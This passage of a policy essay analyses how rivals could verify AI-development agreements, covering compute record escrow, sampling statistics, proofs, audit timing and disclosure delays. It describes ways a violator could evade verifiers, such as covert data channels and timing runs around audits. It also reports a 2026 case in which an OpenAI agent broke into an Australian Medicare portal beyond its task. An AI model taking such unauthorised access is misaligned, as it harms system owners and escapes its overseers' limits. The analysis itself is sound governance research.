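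In a large data center, even a low violation rate can mean many violations. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 chips handling about 17 billion requests a day. The Verifier's 3,000 checks a day would cover about one request in 6 million. A violation rate of 0.1 percent would mean 17 million forbidden requests a day. If the Verifier finds no violations in a month of these checks, it can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.003 percent, which could still mean more than 500,000 forbidden requests a day.

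Random sampling is therefore useful for catching violations that need a lot of computing, such as running an unapproved model for millions of users. It works poorly for rules that a few requests can break. Harack and colleagues warn that even a small amount of use could help someone create a biological or cyber weapon, and that preventing this would mean examining a large proportion of requests.

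### False alarms

Suppose the check wrongly flags one honest record in 10,000. With 3,000 checks a day, an honest Prover would set off about 110 alarms a year. If 0.1 percent of the records broke the rules, there would also be about 1,100 genuine alarms a year, and the Verifier would almost certainly notice the pattern. But if only one record in a million broke the rules, there would be about one genuine alarm a year among the 110 false ones.

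Cankaya warns that the agreement will soon collapse if the Verifier treats every fault as a violation, but that if everyone gets used to faults, a cheating party can blame its own violation on a fault. Cankaya proposes testing the system thoroughly before using it, so that the parties know the typical faults, and agreeing in advance on how an investigation proceeds.

Repeating a check can rule out random faults. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which random memory errors occurred at most about 30 times per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, 200,000 chips would have about one such error a week, and errors would be very unlikely to affect the same computation twice. Repetition is less useful if the software has misclassified the purpose of a request, because it will probably make the same mistake again.

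Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to findings that remain ambiguous. The Verifier can ask for an explanation, take more samples from the suspicious part of the data center, or ask for tests that reveal more information. In an extreme case, it could demand that the Prover switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. They also suggest partial penalties, so that a Prover cannot commit a serious violation through many ambiguous incidents.

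### Computing that leaves no record

Random challenges can find violations only in traffic that the taps have hashed. A Prover might send out the results of secret work by another route, such as radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a page of text would take less than a minute.

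Another method is to test what is in the chips' memory. The Verifier fills the memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. Ordinary working memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds and even a very fast solid-state drive takes a few microseconds, so a slow reply suggests that the data are stored elsewhere and that something else is occupying the memory. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives would take hours. The Verifier could therefore run this test only occasionally. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's over a network.

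Power use provides a rougher check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing could have taken place, given a record of power use. If the limit is low, the Verifier can rule out large hidden workloads. But Kimpson describes it as an open question how well physical measurements can constrain a deceptive operator.

Escrowed records don't cover a data center that the Verifier doesn't know about. As with North Korea's undeclared sites, evidence of it has to come from outside the escrow. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory to their destruction and relying on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

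### Storage and retention

Rinberg and colleagues put the tokens that AI servers generate at roughly one terabyte a day. The taps would also record requests, files and other traffic. Cankaya's cost estimates assume that the total is no more than about 100 times the traffic from requests and answers, though nobody has published what really passes in and out of an AI data center. A range of 1 to 100 terabytes a day therefore seems reasonable. Baker and colleagues quote a 2024 price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, which gives these costs for the drives alone:

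| Traffic per day | Kept for 30 days | Kept for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 30 terabytes, about $1,400 | 365 terabytes, about $16,000 |
| 100 terabytes | 3,000 terabytes, about $135,000 | 36,500 terabytes, about $1.6 million |

Even the highest figure is small for a large data center, where 200,000 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $6 billion. Using a different method, Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for a month would add on the order of 0.01 percent to the cost of processing the data with a large model.

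Training snapshots take up more space. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Saving it every hour for 90 days would take about 4,300 terabytes, which would require about $190,000 worth of drives. To repeat parts of the training, the Prover would also need to save other data that can be several times larger than the weights. A company that can train such a model could still afford this storage.

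Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle than cost. Some AI companies offer business customers a guarantee not to store any of their data, and privacy laws may limit storage too. Baker and colleagues suggest letting large customers keep their own records, exempting customers with very little data, and keeping records only briefly, perhaps for days. For comparison, Cankaya notes that the highest US government logging standard required civilian agencies to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours, until the government withdrew the rule in May 2026.

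Keeping records for only days would largely rule out retroactive screening, since they would be gone before better software arrived. A compromise, based on another suggestion by Baker and colleagues, is for the Verifier to pick a random sample from the hashes, without seeing the data, and for the Prover to store only that sample for later analysis. If the Prover kept everything for 30 days and 3,000 random records a day for several years, the long-term sample would grow by about 1.1 million records a year, or only about nine gigabytes at 2,000 tokens per record and four bytes per token. The Prover would also have to keep every version of the model that produced the sampled records, so that the Verifier could have the computations repeated.

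The sample would be large enough to reveal widespread violations years later. But if a whistleblower reported a specific request after two months, the record of that request would almost certainly be gone. The agreement would also have to state that deleting a record after the agreed date is not a violation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A Prover could avoid secure evaluation environments if it could prove mathematically that a hidden computation obeyed the rules. Zero-knowledge proofs can do this in principle, as in the proposals for tracking warheads. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged these proofs impractical at scale and were unsure whether they could be used to answer most of the questions an AI agreement would raise.

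Cankaya is more hopeful, because the Verifier needs proofs for only a small sample. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that rate, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day, and 3,000 a day would need 28 chips, a tiny share of a data center with 200,000. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long, so 3,000 a day would need 280 chips. The estimate assumes that proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in the tests, which used much smaller models.

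These proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proven answer can differ slightly from the recorded one. Reproducing the chips' exact rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem and would require more computation.

These figures are for inference, and proving training would take far more work. Suppose each training step uses 4 million tokens, or about 2,000 passages of 2,048 tokens. At 803 seconds per passage, one chip would need 18 days to prove that the model had processed them correctly. A proof of the whole step would also have to cover the calculation of the new weights. Even without that calculation, proving 3,000 randomly chosen steps would take 1,000 chips almost two months. A government might accept this much work for one very important model, but probably not for every training run.

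Escrow could still be necessary even if proofs took much less computation. If the Verifier chooses its sample after the computations have run, the Prover needs the data to produce the proofs. The Prover could delete the data immediately only if it proved every computation as it ran. At zkLLM's speed, proving 17 billion requests a day would take about 160 million chips, or roughly 800 for every chip doing the original work. A proof also establishes only the claim that the parties chose when the Prover made it, so the Verifier can check a new claim about old work only if someone has kept the records.

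## How long a delay an AI agreement could tolerate

The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on the time it takes to turn plutonium or uranium into weapon parts, which has hardly changed in decades. An AI agreement would have to keep updating its goals because chips and training methods improve every year. The tolerable delay also varies with the violation, from several months for a slow training run to none for stolen model weights.

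### The length of a training run

If an agreement forbids training a certain kind of model, the breakout time is roughly the time needed to finish the training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, studied 38 of the largest language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It expects training runs to stop getting longer once they reach around nine months, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods.

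A simplified version of the calculation goes as follows. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year and that chips do 1.35 times as much work for the same price. A company that starts a year later therefore gets 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as much out of each day of training. If it needs the model by a fixed date and trains for the last L years before that date, the result is proportional to

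L × 4.05^(−L).

This is largest when L = 1/ln(4.05), which is 0.715 years or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same central estimate, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If past trends continue, the largest runs would reach this length around May 2027, though the date could be more than a year earlier or later.

A run of 8.6 months lasts about 260 days. If the response takes 30 days, the Verifier has about 230 days to find the violation, so a disclosure delay of two or three months would do little harm. But a violator could finish sooner by using more chips. With three times as many, the run would take about 87 days if the work divides perfectly. Chips are also becoming more plentiful. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

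Faster progress shortens the runs further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models from the AI company Anthropic were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If algorithms everywhere improved at double the pace, by a factor of 9 a year instead of 3, the longest sensible run under the formula would be only 4.8 months.

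How long a lead lasts is a better guide to the tolerable delay than the interval between model generations, because companies update their models irregularly. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best model anyone can download was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If a violation gives a company a similar lead, others will have caught up by the time a Verifier opens the records half a year later.

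Another guide is the length of the tasks AI can complete alone, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Globaia, citing METR, reports that this length doubles every 129 days and had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. At that pace, it grows sevenfold in a year, so records that stayed closed for a year would describe systems far weaker than those the Verifier was worried about by then.

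| Measure | Estimate | Time left for verification if the response takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Longest sensible training run | 8.6 months | About 230 days |
| Lead over downloadable models in cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | About 150–180 days |
| Doubling of task length | 129 days | 99 days |
| The same long run with three times the chips | 87 days | 57 days |

These limits apply to the whole verification delay, and the Verifier may need several attempts within that time. An agreement designed to stop a determined violator should therefore plan for a disclosure delay of weeks.

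### Violations that cannot be undone

If inspectors discover a forbidden run before it ends, the Prover can stop it and delete the weights. This does not undo everything, because a model that is two-thirds trained may already be useful, and the researchers will remember what they learned.

Copied weights are much harder to deal with, because the recipient can make further copies and no inspector could prove that none remained. Somebody could send a two-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in 27 minutes. No audit schedule is fast enough to prevent this, so the parties have to slow down the copying. If all outgoing traffic passed through a link limited to one megabyte per second, sending the same file would take 23 days.

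Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor a similar limit for a different purpose. They would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but keep the group's connection to the outside too slow for joining a large training run, though fast enough for answering users' questions. Such limits would lengthen the breakout time for both violations.

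A company can withdraw a dangerous model from its website within hours, but it can't reverse an attack the model has already assisted. Records that arrive late may still identify the culprit and deter others, but preventing the harm requires a check before a developer trains or releases the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes such a check for training. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out chips would confirm the notification before giving the developers access. An agreement could require a similar check before a developer releases a model's weights.

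### Audits during a 90-day run

Suppose a forbidden run takes 90 days and the response takes 30. The Verifier must find the run by day 60. It holds an audit every 12 days, and each audit has a 50 percent chance of finding the run. If the violator starts just after an audit, the next five fall on days 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.5^5 = 97 percent.

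Now suppose that the Verifier may not open any record until it is 45 days old. The first three audits can see only records from before the run began. The audit on day 48 covers the first three days of the run, and the one on day 60 covers the first 15. Only these two audits count, so the chance falls to 1 − 0.5^2, or 75 percent. Other delays give these results:

| Disclosure delay | Audits that count | Chance of finding the run in time |
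|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 97% |
| 14 days | 4 | 94% |
| 30 days | 3 | 88% |
| 45 days | 2 | 75% |
| 60 days | 0 | 0% |

The example assumes that the audits succeed or fail independently, that a response always works and takes 30 days, and that an unfinished model is worthless. It also assumes, generously, that an audit has a 50 percent chance of success even if it covers only three days of the run. If a 50 percent chance requires 12 days of records and smaller amounts give proportionately weaker evidence, the figure for a 45-day delay is 1 − 0.5^(15/12), or 58 percent.

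A violator who knows the audit schedule can reduce the chance of detection further, to 50 percent, by starting at least three days after an audit, because only one later audit can then cover any of the run before the deadline. Random audit dates would make this hard to plan.

The parties can compensate for a long disclosure delay by responding faster. If they agree on sanctions in advance and cut their response time from 30 days to six, the deadline moves to day 84. Four audits then count despite the 45-day delay, and the chance returns to 94 percent.

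The tolerable delay depends mostly on the length of the training run. With a 45-day disclosure delay and a 30-day response, the Verifier cannot stop any run that takes 75 days or less. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, then in two months a model that takes 90 days to train today will take 75 days on the same chips. An agreement that forbids a level of ability would therefore need to shorten its delay regularly, whether or not the parties had come to trust each other. An agreement that limits the amount of computation would age more slowly, because a better algorithm does not let the same chips do more operations in a day. But a better algorithm would let a party train a more capable model without exceeding the limit.

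### The Medicare breach

A 2026 incident gives some idea of how long reporting takes when no agreement sets a deadline. An internal AI agent at OpenAI was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Dates are in Australian time.

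| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 9 |

OpenAI evidently had the records from the start, since it found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but nobody noticed the breach in them for almost eight weeks. Hashing the records as they were made would have stopped OpenAI from changing them later but would not have led anyone to review them sooner.

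The next four weeks of delay were OpenAI's choice. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to complete its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. It apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Government staff then took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email, which it had sent to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.

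The harm seems to have been small. Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, said the agent had accessed aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, but he called the delay utterly unacceptable (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

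This was an accident and OpenAI was not hiding a treaty violation, but the email came 83 days after the breach. In the audit example, a Verifier that learned of the forbidden run after 83 days would have had one week left to stop it.

### Coarse signals first, details later

OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and a full account in September. An AI agreement could divide up its compliance data in the same way, so that the Verifier gets the least sensitive signals immediately:

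| Record | When the Verifier gets it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Stream of hashes from the network taps | Immediately | Whether the recording has stopped |
| Power use and volume of traffic | Daily | Whether the site is doing more work than it declared |
| Chip counts, with cameras at the exits | Continuously or at each visit | Whether chips have left the site |
| First notice of an incident | Within a few days | That something has gone wrong |
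| Random sample of detailed records | After 45 days, in a secure evaluation environment | Whether the sampled work obeyed the rules |
| All detailed records from a suspicious period | Immediately after an agreed trigger, in the same environment | What caused the suspicion |

Power meters can be fitted to existing chips, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that they cannot show what a computation does. They could expose a secret run on chips that the Prover says are idle, but a forbidden run declared as permitted work might use exactly as much power as expected. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work by its power use if a determined state were trying to evade detection, though temporary access to the code could help.

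Suppose that in the 90-day example the coarse signals have a 50 percent chance of raising suspicion early, and that when they do, opening the records immediately reveals the violation 80 percent of the time. This finds 40 percent of violations and misses 60 percent. If the ordinary audits independently miss 25 percent, then 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 percent, escape both methods. The Verifier's chance of detecting a violation rises from 75 to 85 percent, even though most records stay closed for 45 days.

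The drawback is that honest Provers will sometimes set off false alarms and have to open some records early. A data center with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each week has a 41 percent chance of at least one in a year. This is tolerable if the data stay inside a secure evaluation environment. Each trigger should also be a measurable event, such as a gap of more than an hour in the stream of hashes. If the Verifier could trigger early opening simply by declaring itself suspicious, it could bypass the 45-day delay at will.

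### What could work soon

An agreement signed now could not use most of this equipment. Scher and Thiergart wrote that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras if they had permission. They thought one type of secure monitoring device could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Most of the other methods they studied needed years of research.

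Baker and colleagues also think that methods relying on people could be ready first. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors for things like power use. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These need relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower might report a forbidden run on the first day or never, so the parties can't count on a particular delay.

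Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data center computations, but could after five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether verification built into hardware would work between rival states. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

If algorithms kept improving by a factor of 3 a year, a model that now needs 10,000 chips for 90 days would in five years need only about 40. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so those methods would miss such a run. Harack and colleagues assume that verification will eventually have to cover small data centers too, partly because companies may learn to spread a training run across many sites. Whether or not verification expands that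 far, a rule is most likely to work if it covers the most advanced models of the day, which still need large numbers of chips.

### Mandatory waits

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a different kind of delay, in which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its safeguards, according to The Straits Times.

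Requiring a company to wait before using a newly trained model could make late verification more useful, but only if the company obeys. Suppose a company declares a 90-day training run, secretly breaks a rule during it, and must then wait 60 days before using the model. To leave time for a 30-day response before the wait ends, the Verifier must find the violation by day 120. Even with a 45-day disclosure delay, seven audits count, and the chance of success is 99 percent.

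Checking that a company observes the wait requires much faster evidence. If a company starts using its new model on the first day of a 60-day wait, its records stay closed for 45 days, and the response takes another 30, action would come on day 75, when the company would be allowed to use the model anyway. A 14-day wait would require almost immediate detection.

One suitable tool is the use of evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees, which is among the five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They can see what a company is doing without waiting for an escrow to open, but a government would be very unlikely to give a foreign rival's evaluators the same access.

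VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want laboratories to prove that their safety measures work before building more capable systems. Asking for limits does not commit a company to any particular wait, and Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone.

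Amodei's plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The White House adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In September, Karpf (2026) had already asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether AI companies should police themselves, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Their objection is a good reason to make the Verifier independent of the companies, but it doesn't help us judge whether 60 days is too long or too short.

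The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa made a more basic objection in June, when Anthropic first raised the idea of a slowdown. He told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of one and that Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, would never slow down. Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, as Karpf notes, but that response doesn't commit him to slowing down. Reliable verification would let each company see whether its rivals were slowing down. Anthropic said in June that it wanted to help build the systems a credible slowdown would require and to discuss what verification might look like, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

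Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

### The United States and China

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than an escrow would require. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes the concrete result as a continuing dialogue and a plan to discuss how the two countries would notify each other of incidents. Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under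 human control.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

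US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this would work. This would be a difficult commitment to verify first. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work, because the systems are mobile and governments are unwilling to expose them.

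Neither summit has led to a publicly known verification scheme. Trump opposes global regulation, which makes a large inspection body unlikely for now, though the United States and China could still reach a narrow agreement. Xi supports coordination, but it is unclear whether China would let anyone monitor its data centers.

Incident notification is the most modest of these ideas and probably the easiest to accept, because each government decides what to report. The parties could make it more useful by setting a deadline for a first notice, with details to follow. But a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened the first eight weeks of delay in the Medicare case. To shorten that part, the agreement would also have to require companies to check their own records regularly.
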